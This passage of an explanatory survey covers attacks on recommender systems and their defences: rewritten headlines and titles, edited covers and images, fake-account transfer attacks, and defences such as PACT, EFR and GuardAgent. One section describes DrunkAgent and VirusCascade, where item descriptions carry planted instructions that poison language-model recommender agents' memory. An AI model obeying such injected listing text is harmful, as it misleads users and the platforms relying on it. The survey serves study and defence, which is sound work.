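They also combined PUDA's profiles with two of the simple edits, TextFooler and DeepWordBug. On all three datasets, this worked better than combining the same edits with random or bandwagon profiles. So the profiles contribute to the result, but the separate effect of PUDA's rewriting remains uncertain. PUDA's version scores highest in the paper's comparison of rewritten titles, but those scores also include the effect of the fake accounts.

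PUDA uses two tests to limit how much a title may change. The new title's sentence vector must have a similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. On the beauty data, the two titles must also share at least 70% of their combined words. PUDA's version of the eyebrow pencil's title shares only about 45%, and it adds a durability claim and a package size that weren't in the original. This can happen because PUDA keeps the best version it has found when it runs out of attempts. Such added claims may be true, but neither test checks them.

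### Training a model to give rewrites the same score

PACT, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, trains a recommender to give an original headline and its rewrites similar scores. It first collects rewrites of the training articles, using 12 prompts for particular styles or tones and four fine-tuned attack models of the ATR and LANCE types. A screening step removes rewrites that change the facts.

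Whenever an article appears in training, PACT draws one of its rewrites at random and computes a penalty:

penalty = [(score of rewrite − score of original) / τ]²

Here τ is a constant that reflects how widely the model's scores normally vary. If τ is 0.5, the two budget headlines from the earlier example give a penalty of (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64. The training loss is the ordinary click loss plus 0.3 times the average penalty. The click loss is necessary because a model that gave every article the same score would have a penalty of zero.

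Because the defence draws one rewrite at a time, the computation in each training step doesn't grow with the number of rewrites collected. The defence also adds no computation when the recommender serves readers.

Google's Gemma models wrote all the headlines used in the attacks, and Chen and colleagues excluded all Gemma models from the defence. They also tested PACT without any examples of the attack it would face, and they retrained the attacks against the defended recommender. The table shows how many places a target gained on average.

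| Attack and victim model | No defence | PACT | PACT trained without this attack | PACT, attack retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATR, NAML | 1,215 | 265 | 342 | 258 |
| ATR, NRMS | 1,789 | 901 | 986 | 884 |
| ATR, LSTUR | 672 | −79 | 9 | −73 |
| LANCE, NAML | 1,444 | 205 | 299 | 213 |
| LANCE, NRMS | 2,275 | 1,271 | 1,354 | 1,249 |
| LANCE, LSTUR | 959 | 50 | 128 | 47 |

PACT removes most of the gain on NAML and nearly all of it on LSTUR, but only about half on NRMS. It works almost as well when its training data leaves out the attack being tested, which suggests that different rewriters exploit some of the same features of wording.

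The results for retrained attacks are encouraging but don't rule out a successful adaptive attack. In four of the six cases, the retrained attack did slightly worse than the old one. Retraining evidently didn't find the best available attack in those cases, since an attacker who knew about the defence could have reused the old headlines. Retraining used the same procedures and budget as before, and an attacker who designed a new procedure against PACT might do better.

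PACT reduces the number of promoted headlines less than it reduces the average gain. Under LANCE on NRMS, the target moved up in 61.4% of reader-article pairs without a defence and in 55.4% with PACT. If rewriting had no consistent effect, the figure would probably be near 50%.

PACT also seems to hurt some harmless rewrites. The average fall caused by prompted rewriting grew from 98 to 310 places on NAML and from 384 to 565 on LSTUR, even though PACT's penalty applies to rises and falls alike and should make such rewriting matter less in both directions. An editor who improved a headline in good faith could therefore lose more readers under PACT.

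These losses also make one of the paper's summary results look better than it is. With all 16 sources, the three attacks on NAML gain an average of only 53 places, but that figure combines gains of 205 and 265 with a loss of 310. Training on rewrites from a single prompted source already reduced the average gain from about 850 places to 372, so the method accounts for much of the benefit, rather than the variety of sources.

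Two existing defences that also train on rewritten text did less well than PACT. Source Bias was designed to stop recommenders from favouring machine-written text, and SheepDog comes from fake-news detection. In LANCE attacks on NRMS, targets gained 1,758 places with Source Bias and 1,693 with an adapted version of SheepDog, compared with 1,271 with PACT.

PACT had little effect on accuracy in these tests. NDCG@10 fell by 0.3% on NAML and 0.8% on NRMS and rose by 0.5% on LSTUR. The largest loss on any of the four accuracy measures was 1.3%. The experiment compares the two versions of each model on data that includes the 300 LANCE headlines, so it does not directly test the abstract's claim that performance on clean data stays virtually intact. However, those headlines make up less than 1% of the catalogue, so results on unaltered headlines are probably similar.

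### Editing words and pictures together

Some recommenders use language models that process both text and images. In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attack such systems by editing one item's title and picture, without querying the recommender. The attack relies on how these recommenders compress each listing before comparing it with others. Guan and colleagues expect a feature to count most if it survives this compression and appears in both the text and the picture. They call these built-in, unstated preferences "decision criteria".

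C3H extracts phrases from the title that also match the picture and gives each phrase two scores:

survival = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − V)

agreement = position weight × match with the picture

C measures how central the phrase is to the text, and V measures a public image encoder's attention to the matching part of the picture. A phrase with C = 0.5 and V = 0.4 has a survival score of 0.7. The position weight is 1 for a phrase in the title and 0.5 for one in the body, so a phrase whose match with the picture is 0.3 has an agreement score of 0.3 in the title and 0.15 in the body. To find the best phrase, C3H ranks the phrases on each score, rescales the ranks and multiplies them.

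It then moves that phrase to the front and deletes filler words, without adding any new words. For the picture, it chooses among the original, three crops and a version with adjusted contrast and brightness. A seller could make all of these changes for ordinary reasons.

The main victim model was VIP5, which combines a small language model with image features from CLIP, a public encoder. C3H also uses CLIP to plan its edits, so the attacker effectively knows part of the victim model. Guan and colleagues therefore tested the same edits on Qwen2-VL, which has a different image encoder. The table shows HR@20 for prompts without worked examples.

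| Dataset | VIP5, best of 15 other attacks | VIP5, C3H | Qwen2-VL, best of 15 other attacks | Qwen2-VL, C3H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroLens (short videos) | 19.0% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Amazon beauty products | 3.5% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Amazon sports products | 9.6% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 18.7% |

With worked examples in the prompt, C3H still did best on the sports data, but several image attacks beat it on Qwen2-VL for the other two datasets.

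The hit rates look high because the recommender ranked only about 100 candidates, including the target. A random ordering would give an HR@20 of about 20%, so only the MicroLens result on VIP5 is above chance.

The targets were also few and unusual, with nine on MicroLens, 14 on the beauty data and six on the sports data, none of which appeared in any top 20 before the attack. Items that start this low tend to rise after almost any change. On MicroLens, all 15 other attacks raised the hit rate on VIP5 from zero to between 15% and 20%. C3H still reached 17.6% when Guan and colleagues chose the phrase at random, so its method of choosing phrases adds about ten percentage points on MicroLens, and only 2.5 on the beauty data.

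Editing the text alone had limited effect. On VIP5, it gave a hit rate of 18.1% on MicroLens and 1.5% on the beauty data. Editing the picture alone gave 16.7% and 3.6%, and editing both gave 27.4% and 6.2%.

Three filters that look for unusual listings changed the hit rate on MicroLens by less than half a percentage point, because the edited titles used only the original words and the pictures resembled normal product photos. Guan and colleagues suggest that platforms could convert listings to a standard form or monitor edits, but they haven't tested either. They tested research models rather than commercial shopping assistants, and say that C3H's effect on deployed platforms has not yet been established.

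VenomRec, an attack that Guan and colleagues cite, also coordinates changes to text and images. But it poisons the data used to fine-tune the recommender, so it requires access to that data or to the training process.

### Recommender agents that keep a memory

Some recommenders consist of language-model agents that keep a written memory and update it as they learn about users and items. If a seller adds a misleading claim to a listing and an agent stores it in memory, the claim may influence later recommendations even after the seller restores the original text.

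*DrunkAgent* (2026) targets this memory. According to Yang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DrunkAgent, the attack alters the target item's description and needs no access to the model's internals. The altered description contains text that the agent may treat as an instruction instead of as product information. This is a form of prompt injection, to which language models that process text from outsiders are generally vulnerable.

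*VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attacks collaborative reflection, in which recommender agents together revise what they have learned. If agents share their conclusions, one manipulated listing could affect the memories of agents that never processed it. A platform would then have to find and correct those memories as well as the listing.

### Detecting manipulated text

GuardAgent, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, uses language models to write and revise its own detection rules:

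1. A language model drafts a few general rules, for example about exaggerated claims or odd spelling.
2. The detector receives pairs of texts, one genuine and one manipulated, and uses the rules to decide which is which.
3. After three mistakes, a language model compares the failed pairs and revises the rules.
4. To judge a new text, the detector applies the final rules and looks at the three most similar labelled examples.

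Yang and colleagues tested it on the six character-, word- and sentence-level attacks described earlier, using titles of musical instruments on Amazon and names of businesses on Yelp.

| Detector | Amazon, attacks detected | Amazon, false alarms | Yelp, attacks detected | Yelp, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
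| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Language model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Perplexity detector | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The perplexity detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It catches almost nothing, perhaps because genuine product titles are often strings of keywords that also get low probability. GuardAgent is best at finding misspellings and openly promotional additions. It is weaker on word substitutions, especially on Yelp, where genuine business names already vary a lot.

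The test data contained equal numbers of genuine and manipulated texts. As with fake accounts, false alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. At the Amazon rates, if sellers had manipulated 1% of a million listings, GuardAgent would find 8,800 of those 10,000 and wrongly flag 29,700 genuine ones. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences.

In a separate test, GuardAgent learned from the six simpler attacks and then detected every DrunkAgent description, with almost no false alarms, even though it had never seen that attack. But the DrunkAgent example in the paper is easy to recognize because it has heavy punctuation, unusual formatting and an open request to rank the product first. A description that influenced an agent with ordinary sales language would be a harder test.

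Yang and colleagues included only attacks that had successfully promoted an item. This focuses the test on harmful edits, but it also means the detector learned from cases whose effect was already known. They didn't test it on rewrites from TextSimu, ATR or LANCE, or on C3H's edits. Rules about exaggerated claims and strange formatting may not help much against C3H, which only deletes and reorders the seller's own words.

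## How far editing an item alone can raise it

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can gain by editing an item without adding accounts or clicks. Some think the risk is limited because platforms re-encode every upload, which destroys carefully calculated pixel changes, and because real users' behaviour soon outweighs the seller's text and images. They expect adversarial training to protect against the remaining attacks.

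The clearest evidence for the opposite view, that easy edits are enough once a model processes content, comes from generative engines, which retrieve a few products or pages and use a language model to pick the best answer to a query. *SCI-Defense* (2026) examines 1,152 optimized attacks, in which the attacked item reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% of queries without the attack. But these engines choose among a handful of texts, whereas a recommender ranks a whole catalogue using data on each person's past behaviour.

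Six things could limit what an edit achieves in a recommender. The table shows how far researchers have measured each one.

| Possible limit | Measured? |
|---|---|
| The model makes little use of the edited field | Yes, but mostly as lost accuracy, not as attack success |
| Interaction data outweighs content | Partly, and mainly for items with few or no interactions |
| Upload processing destroys the edit | Yes, in a simulation |
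| The edit has to keep the item's meaning | Partly, with automatic checks and in neighbouring fields |
| Many sellers edit at once | Not in the attack experiments described here |
| Users' later clicks correct the ranking | Not in the attack experiments described here |

### Whether the model uses the edited field

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, tested how much 14 recommenders depend on text and images. They replaced the text features, the image features or both with constants or random noise, retrained each model and measured the loss of accuracy on three Amazon datasets.

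Text mattered much more than images. The table shows the fall in NDCG@10 on baby products for three graph-based models.

| Model | Text and images replaced | Only text replaced |
|---|---|---|
| FREEDOM | 29.5% | 28.0% |
| DRAGON | 43.0% | 22.2% |
| LGMRec | 31.7% | 18.4% |

Replacing only the images had little effect on most models, and one model became slightly more accurate on the clothing data. VBPR barely changed even when it lost both images and text. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) ran a similar comparison with noise and concluded that such recommenders benefit from meaningful content, though one of its models gained relatively little.

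These tests don't measure how easily an attacker can exploit a field. VBPR hardly needed text or images on Amazon sports products, yet the white-box attack by Xian and colleagues worked well against it there. Although a model can learn much the same preferences from clicks alone, one trained with content still gives that content weight.

Some large platforms use content in their recommendations. The *SAIL-Embedding Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind ByteDance's video app Douyin, describes an encoder that processes a video's cover, key frames, tags, captions, music and speech. Its output raised the AUC of Douyin's feed-ranking model by 0.1%. This measures the gain from adding one encoder to an existing system, so it doesn't show how much the system depends on content in total. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the rival platform Kuaishou, describes a system that combines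 captions, visual features and text recognized in the picture with signals from user behaviour. In its examples, matching on content features alone paired videos that showed similar objects, such as fruit or wine, but belonged to different categories.

Public descriptions of ranking systems can leave unclear how far editing an item alone can raise it. Douyin launched a website about its algorithm on March 30, 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* quotes the company as saying that its algorithms link user behaviour to content features "rather than understanding the content itself". This does not rule out manipulation, because a model can respond to a hashtag without understanding the video.

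X's documentation from May 2026 says that its ranking model learns relevance entirely from sequences of user engagement, without hand-built content features. Rewording a post on X would therefore probably affect its rank mainly through people's reactions, but none of the work described here tested this.

### Visible edits that survive processing

Wang, Cao and colleagues directly test how upload processing affects REAP, their attack on video covers and titles. Their simulated platform compresses each upload with the H.264 video standard, rescales it to between 540 and 1,080 pixels wide, crops it half the time and saves the cover as a JPEG. The settings vary randomly between uploads.

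This processing almost completely defeated a white-box pixel attack. The attack put a video in the top 500 for 91.5% of the intended viewers before processing and for only 0.6% afterwards, less than a random ordering would achieve. The test used 60 videos and a recommender built on SigLIP, a public encoder similar to CLIP.

REAP makes edits that anyone can see. It can put a short caption on the cover, paste in part of a popular cover, shift the colours, crop the picture and add three hashtags to the title. A language model proposes about 280 captions for each group of viewers, based on titles popular with that group. The attacker then uses 120 of the 200 queries to try random combinations and the other 80 to adjust the position, size and colour of the best one. The random combinations achieve most of the gain, and the adjustments add only about three points.

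The experiment used MicroLens-100K, a public dataset with 100,000 users, 19,738 short videos and 719,405 comments. Wang, Cao and colleagues made 1,000 videos cold by removing all their interactions, then attacked 300 of them. They aimed each video at three groups whose interests it didn't match: fans of games, of anime, and of film and television. They scored the final edit on 1,000 users per group who were not used in the search.

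The table shows the average gain in rank, in percentage points of the catalogue. The first two recommenders rank videos by cover and title alone, using either CLIP or SigLIP. The hybrid also learns an ID vector for each warm video.

| | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Same search with random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| REAP's effect on users outside the target groups | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
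| Share of intended viewers with the video in their top 500 | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

On the SigLIP model, a gain of 32.0 points moves a video up about 6,300 places. In smaller trials, cover text or hashtags alone raised a video by 15 to 20 points, and the two together raised it by about 30. Ordinary picture enhancement had no effect. An attacker who chose the edit using a surrogate model, without querying the victim, still gained 24.0 points.

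The search mainly finds covers and titles that the model overrates for everybody. Random words from other videos' titles produced 25.7 points of the 32.0-point gain, so matching the words to the target group added only 6.3. There was also a 25.6-point gain among viewers outside the target groups.

Adding a caption doesn't always help. When a creator repeated the video's title on its cover, the video fell by 8.5 points among its real commenters on the undefended model that uses covers and titles. The attacker gains by testing many edits and keeping the one the model scores highest.

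"Reach" in this experiment means a place in the top 500 of 19,738 videos. A feed displays far fewer than 500 videos at once, so none of these figures show that people would see the video. A random ordering would put any given video in the top 500 for 2.5% of users, so REAP raised reach on the SigLIP model from below chance to about six times chance. Wang, Cao and colleagues don't report how often a video reached the top ten.

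On many platforms, a second model would re-rank those 500 candidates using more information. The experiment has no such stage, so a video that enters its top 500 could still go unseen on such a platform. The experiment was also offline and used comments as a stand-in for views. People comment on only a small and unusual share of what they watch, so the simulated audience may respond differently from a real one.

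### How much interaction data protects

REAP's gain was 12.7 points smaller against the hybrid ranker than against the SigLIP model. This protection is indirect, because a cold video has no ID vector of its own. The reduction came from the gain that random words can achieve, which fell from 25.7 to 12.2 points. The extra gain from matching words to the audience stayed about the same, at 6.3 points against SigLIP and 7.1 against the hybrid.

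A likely explanation is that a content-only model can predict popularity only from covers and titles, so it learns which features popular videos share, and the attacker imitates them. In a hybrid, the ID vectors can account for much of the popularity, so the content part may learn less about it. Wang, Cao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The results also don't show how quickly the attacker's advantage fades after a video collects its first ten or 100 interactions, because all 300 targets had none. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues on an LLM-based recommender, simple title edits had small and uneven effects on unpopular items, and adding fake accounts usually strengthened those effects. This fits the idea that text alone has limited influence, but these experiments didn't test established items either.

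### Keeping the meaning

A seller who has to describe an item truthfully has fewer edits to choose from, but REAP doesn't require its edits to be truthful. In one example, it used a caption and three hashtags to promote a cooking video to game fans, and the video rose by 43 points. Creators have the tools to make every edit, but no human judged whether the edited covers were misleading or whether a moderator would remove them.

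Truthful edits can still work well in related systems, such as language models that re-rank shopping results. *E-GEO* (2025) tests product rewrites on these models. The most effective rewrites preserved the facts, emphasized concrete attributes, organized the information for comparison and matched the wording to what buyers wanted. With a simple defence in place, better content improved rankings more than manipulation did. If the same holds for recommenders, a rule against false claims would reduce the harm to buyers but wouldn't stop sellers from writing for the ranking model. *E-GEO* leaves out personalization, so it can't show how well such rewrites would work when rankings also depend on a user's history.

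### Many sellers and later clicks

REAP measures what happens when only one creator edits. Suppose five new videos have scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34, and a bright caption adds 0.05 to any of them. The lowest-ranked video moves into first place if only its creator adds a caption, but the order doesn't change if all five creators do.

Most of REAP's gain is of this general kind, so much of it should cancel out among creators who all edit, though they would still gain at the expense of those who don't. The model would also eventually train on the edited covers and might learn that captions no longer signal popularity. *CHASE* (2026) and *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) study such competition among publishers, but the attack experiments on recommenders don't include it. Even Chen and colleagues, who rewrote 300 news headlines at once,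 changed less than 1% of the catalogue.

Users' reactions could either reinforce an edit's effect or undo it. A misleading cover may attract a viewer who leaves after two seconds. A platform that learns mainly from clicks would count this as a success, while one that learns from viewing time would count it as a failure. According to Feng, Douyin tracks viewing time as well as likes, follows and shares, so misleading covers could lose their advantage there after the first viewers. REAP's data can't show whether this happens, because it records comments but not viewing time.

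### Retesting adversarial training

Wang, Cao and colleagues found that real edits shift an item's stored features much further than the UAT-MC defence from Xian and colleagues can allow for in training. When they trained UAT-MC against shifts larger than 0.1, recommendation quality collapsed.

They retested UAT-MC and AMR, the older defence against altered images, on a SigLIP model that uses the footage as well as the cover and title. They also built a defence called strategic training, which uses real edits. Every three rounds of training, it picks the most successful of 12 prepared REAP edits for each pair of video and audience, and penalizes the model if that edit changes the score.

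The table compares these defences with a model that uses only the footage. NDCG@10 measures accuracy on warm videos. Cold recall is the share of tests in which a cold video that a user had commented on reached that user's top 100.

| Model | NDCG@10 | Cold recall | REAP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0475 | 11.3% | 29.2 |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 14.2% | 16.5 |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 11.4% | 16.4 |
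| AMR | 0.0304 | 14.9% | 2.4 |
| Footage only | 0.0210 | 17.0% | 0 |

UAT-MC and strategic training nearly halve the attack's gain but lower NDCG@10 by about 13% to 14%. AMR removes most of the gain but lowers NDCG@10 by 36%. It also ranks cold videos better and warm ones worse. Together, these results suggest that the model has largely stopped using covers and titles.

AMR's protection may depend heavily on the training setup. On a model without footage, Wang, Cao and colleagues could train only against shifts of 0.02 without losing too much accuracy. REAP still gained 30.4 points with AMR and 30.2 with UAT-MC, compared with 32.0 without a defence. In a separate test with new keywords and fonts, neither AMR nor UAT-MC reduced the gain, while strategic training reduced it from 18.5 points to 10.0.

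Hiding the text on covers doesn't solve the problem either. In a test on 100 videos, REAP still gained 29.6 points, because the title and hashtags remained.

The strategic penalty has to apply to falls in score as well as rises, as PACT's penalty does for headlines. When Wang, Cao and colleagues penalized only rises, the model learned to lower the score of anything that looked edited. REAP's gain became negative, but a creator who repeated their own title on the cover also lost 39.6 points.

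Robust training did much better on the hybrid ranker, where strategic training cut REAP's gain from 20.5 points to 4.8 and NDCG@10 fell only from 0.0530 to 0.0524. Robustness therefore has to reduce quality for the content models in this study, but not for every recommender.

### Ranking new videos by their footage

The footage-only model ranks warm videos poorly but ranks cold ones better than all the others do. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore propose a defence called Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), which keeps the ordinary model for warm videos and ranks cold ones mainly by 16 frames from the whole video. EFR blurs any text in the frames so that a creator can't evade it by moving a caption from the cover into the footage.

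The cover and title can still adjust the score, but only within a fixed limit. In simplified notation:

video's vector = b + γgr

Here b is the vector computed from the footage, and r is the vector computed from the cover and title. The model rescales r so that its length is at most 1. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to shrink the adjustment when the footage doesn't support the cover and title. The operator chooses γ.

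The score is the dot product of this vector with the user's vector h, which has length 1:

score = h·b + γg(h·r)

The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so h·r lies between −1 and 1. Since g is at most 1, the last term lies between −γ and γ. So a cover or title can't move the score more than γ from what it would be with the footage alone.

With γ = 0.02, a video whose footage scores 0.60 must end up between 0.58 and 0.62, whatever the creator writes. If the original packaging put it at 0.58, an edit could in principle raise it by 0.04, or twice γ. The limit holds even for edits that no attacker has tried, and it doesn't depend on how well the gate works.

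To turn this into a limit on rank, EFR calculates what position the video would have for each user if its score were γ above its footage score. The average rise from its original position is the certified gain. This is usually larger than any real attack can achieve, because one cover can't be ideal for every user.

Cold and warm videos are scored by different models but also have to appear in one list. EFR merges them by percentile, so a cold video in the top 2% of its model's ranking is placed beside warm videos in the top 2% of theirs. When Wang, Cao and colleagues merged standardized scores instead, cold videos filled 46% of the top ten and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

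The table shows the results for different limits. Here, NDCG@10 measures accuracy on warm videos when cold ones compete for the same places.

| γ | NDCG@10 | Cold recall | REAP's gain | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 11.3% | 29.2 | None |
| 0 | 0.0454 | 16.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0451 | 17.0% | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0452 | 16.8% | 10.9 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0458 | 15.6% | 17.4 | 27.7 |
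| 0.2 | 0.0465 | 14.1% | 23.4 | 38.8 |

With the defence set to γ = 0.02, REAP gains 5.4 points, or about 1,070 places, and no edit to the cover or title can gain more than 7.5 points on average. Reach rises from 3.3% to 5.0% with the defence and from 1.6% to 12.8% without it. However, Wang, Cao and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 before seeing any results, and REAP still gains 17.4 points at that setting.

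Setting γ = 0, so that the recommender ignores covers and titles, removes the attack and lowers cold recall by only 0.6 percentage points compared with γ = 0.02. Many operators would probably prefer that simpler option on this dataset.

The comparison with adversarial training also favours EFR, because EFR uses separate models for warm and cold videos, while AMR and UAT-MC each rank both with one model. An operator could use an AMR model for cold videos only and keep the ordinary one for warm videos. This might avoid most of AMR's loss of accuracy, but it wouldn't provide a guarantee. Wang, Cao and colleagues don't report this combination.

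Footage isn't always the better signal for new videos. On a second, smaller dataset of 8,779 videos, EFR at γ = 0.02 with SigLIP reduced REAP's gain from 31.6 points to 5.0, but cold recall stayed at about 3.5%. With CLIP, cold recall fell from 2.9% to 2.5%. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest a larger γ for material such as static slideshows, whose frames contain little information. EFR also ignores sound and speech.

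The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the footage. Wang, Cao and colleagues replaced part of each video with footage from another that was popular with the intended viewers. On the footage-only ranking, which EFR follows closely, replacing 5% gained 3.4 points and replacing half gained 23.9. A recommender should respond to such a change, because the video contains different material. To stop creators from profiting from copied footage, a platform would have to identify its source.

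## Which attacks carry over from one model or dataset to another

An attacker who plans on a surrogate model needs the result to work on the victim model as well. Researchers call this transfer, and they use the word for three different things:

- Transfer between models, where the operator trains a different kind of recommender on the same data that the attacker used for planning.
- Transfer between datasets, where the attacker plans with one set of users and interactions and the victim model learns from another.
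- Transfer to a live service, where the model and the data both differ from the attacker's, the operator keeps retraining, and filters may remove the fake accounts.

Most of the experiments described so far test only transfer between models. Transfer between datasets is harder even to define for fake accounts, because a fake profile is a list of items. A profile computed for Gowalla lists places, for example, so an attacker can't use it on a site that sells books. An edited picture or title doesn't have this problem, since a seller can upload it to any platform that carries the item.

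### Planning against a perturbed surrogate

Xie and colleagues designed the SharpAP attack to transfer between models. It builds on RevAdv, a gradient attack that Tang and colleagues published in 2020. In a test on MovieLens-1M with fake accounts equal to 1% of users, RevAdv used WRMF, a form of matrix factorization, as its surrogate and raised HR@10 on that model by 32%. The same fake profiles raised HR@10 by 16% on BPR, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL, a graph model that extends LightGCN. Xie and colleagues conclude that RevAdv fits its profiles too closely to the surrogate.

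SharpAP adds one step to each round of a gradient attack. After training the surrogate model, the attacker shifts the model's parameters a short distance ε in the direction that weakens the attack most, then uses this shifted model to compute the changes to the fake profiles.

Suppose the surrogate has two parameters, and the attack loss rises by 3 per unit of the first and 4 per unit of the second. The steepest direction is (0.6, 0.8), so a step of length ε = 0.05 in that direction shifts the parameters by (0.03, 0.04). This raises the attack loss by about 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25. Profiles that still work after such a shift should depend less on the surrogate's exact parameters.

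The extra step adds little running time, lengthening RevAdv's run on MovieLens-1M from 465 to 483 seconds. It also works with other gradient attacks, and Xie and colleagues added it to five of them.

### Hit rates on the surrogate and on other models

The table shows HR@20 for RevAdv with and without SharpAP, again with WRMF as the surrogate and a 1% budget. Any one of five target items again counts as a hit. Figures after ± are the variation Xie and colleagues report over ten runs, and percentages in brackets are gains relative to no attack. SimGCL is another graph model, which adds noise to the vectors during training.

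| Dataset | Victim model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | WRMF | 6.14% ± 0.5 | 7.43% ± 0.4 (+21%) | 7.83% ± 0.2 (+28%) |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 2.94% ± 0.3 | 3.33% ± 0.3 (+13%) | 4.34% ± 0.2 (+48%) |
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 4.17% ± 0.7 | 4.91% ± 0.3 (+18%) | 6.42% ± 0.2 (+54%) |
| MovieLens-1M | SGL | 1.71% ± 0.2 | 1.96% ± 0.1 (+15%) | 2.29% ± 0.2 (+34%) |
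| MovieLens-1M | SimGCL | 1.52% ± 0.04 | 2.03% ± 0.05 (+34%) | 2.34% ± 0.05 (+54%) |
| Gowalla | WRMF | 1.19% ± 0.05 | 1.35% ± 0.05 (+13%) | 1.42% ± 0.04 (+19%) |
| Gowalla | BPR | 1.45% ± 0.06 | 1.60% ± 0.05 (+10%) | 1.89% ± 0.03 (+30%) |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.99% ± 0.06 | 1.65% ± 0.04 (+67%) | 2.13% ± 0.01 (+115%) |
| Gowalla | SGL | 0.97% ± 0.05 | 1.61% ± 0.02 (+66%) | 1.93% ± 0.03 (+99%) |
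| Gowalla | SimGCL | 1.10% ± 0.04 | 1.44% ± 0.05 (+31%) | 1.62% ± 0.03 (+47%) |

On Gowalla, RevAdv worked much better on all three graph models than on the model it was planned on. It reached about 87 more people on LightGCN and 21 more on WRMF. These differences are well outside the reported variation, so attacks don't always weaken when they transfer, even though the one in the opening example did.

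Comparing an attack's gains on different victim models is a poor way to measure transfer, because some models are easier to manipulate than others. On Gowalla, accounts that clicked on random items raised LightGCN's hit rate by 0.16 percentage points. That equals RevAdv's gain on WRMF, even though the random accounts were created without a surrogate model.

For a fairer test, which keeps the victim the same and changes the surrogate, Xie and colleagues also ran the attacks on MovieLens-1M with LightGCN as the surrogate. RevAdv raised LightGCN's hit rate from 4.17% to 5.32% when it was planned on LightGCN, and planning on WRMF had achieved about 64% of that gain. Against WRMF, planning on LightGCN achieved 69% of the gain from planning on WRMF itself. Using a mismatched surrogate therefore reduced the attack's effect by about a third in these two cases.

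Using a surrogate from the same family as the target model doesn't necessarily help an attack carry over. SGL is built on LightGCN, but its hit rate was 1.82% when RevAdv was planned on LightGCN and 1.96% when it was planned on WRMF. The difference is within the reported variation.

SharpAP improved the hit rate in all 75 combinations of five attacks, five victim models and three datasets. The combinations aren't independent, but this consistency is better evidence than any single result. Part of the benefit doesn't come from transfer, since SharpAP also improved the hit rate on WRMF, where the surrogate and the victim are the same kind of model. But on Gowalla it added 0.07 points on WRMF and 0.18 to 0.48 points on the other four models, so it seems to help more when the surrogate and the victim differ.

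There are two reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. On MovieLens-1M, SimGCL's hit rate without an attack is 1.52% in one set of results and 2.42% in the other. If 2.42% were correct for both, RevAdv would have lowered the hit rate in the table. The averages for RevAdv with SharpAP on WRMF and BPR are also identical for the two surrogates, which would be a surprising coincidence.

The gains are small on Amazon-book, the largest dataset. RevAdv used 526 fake accounts to reach between 5 and 27 more people, depending on the victim model, and SharpAP increased this to between 13 and 38. On MovieLens-1M, a random ordering would put at least one of the five targets in the top 20 for about 3.1% of users. Even with SharpAP, the targets reached a smaller share than that on SGL and SimGCL.

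SharpAP mainly helps attacks promote items that are already popular. For targets among the top 20% by popularity on MovieLens-1M, adding SharpAP to RevAdv raised the targets' hit rate on LightGCN from 10.27% to 13.26%, or about 180 more people. For targets in the other 80%, it rose from 0.78% to 0.88%, or about six more people.

The same caution applies to attacks on one group of users. Xie and colleagues report a 600% improvement over RevAdv when promoting unpopular films to women on WRMF. The difference in HR@10 between women and men rose from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points. If the difference came entirely from women, this would be an increase from about 2 to 18 of the 1,705 women in the data.

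An attack also has to carry over to a model with defences that the attacker didn't plan for. Xie and colleagues tested three defences: removing suspected fake accounts, adding protective fake users to the training data, and adversarial training with a separate shift size for each user. On LightGCN, these lowered SharpAP's HR@10 from 2.59% to between 2.16% and 2.53%. RevAdv reached only 1.86% without a defence. The comparison doesn't include the hit rate without an attack, so how much of SharpAP's gain remained under the defences is unknown.

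### The premise of the transfer bound

Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why SharpAP should transfer. In simplified notation, their bound is

attack loss on victim ≤ attack loss on surrogate + ε × slope + (K/2) × ε²

The slope measures how steeply the attack loss rises around the surrogate's parameters, and K limits how quickly that slope can change. With a loss of 2 on the surrogate, a slope of 5, ε = 0.05 and K = 10, the loss on the victim can't exceed 2 + 0.25 + 0.0125, or about 2.26. An ordinary attack reduces only the first term, while SharpAP reduces the first two together.

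The bound applies only if the victim's parameters are within a distance ε of the surrogate's. Xie and colleagues consider this reasonable because both models learn user and item vectors from the same interactions. But the distance between two sets of vectors is a poor measure of whether the models rank items alike.

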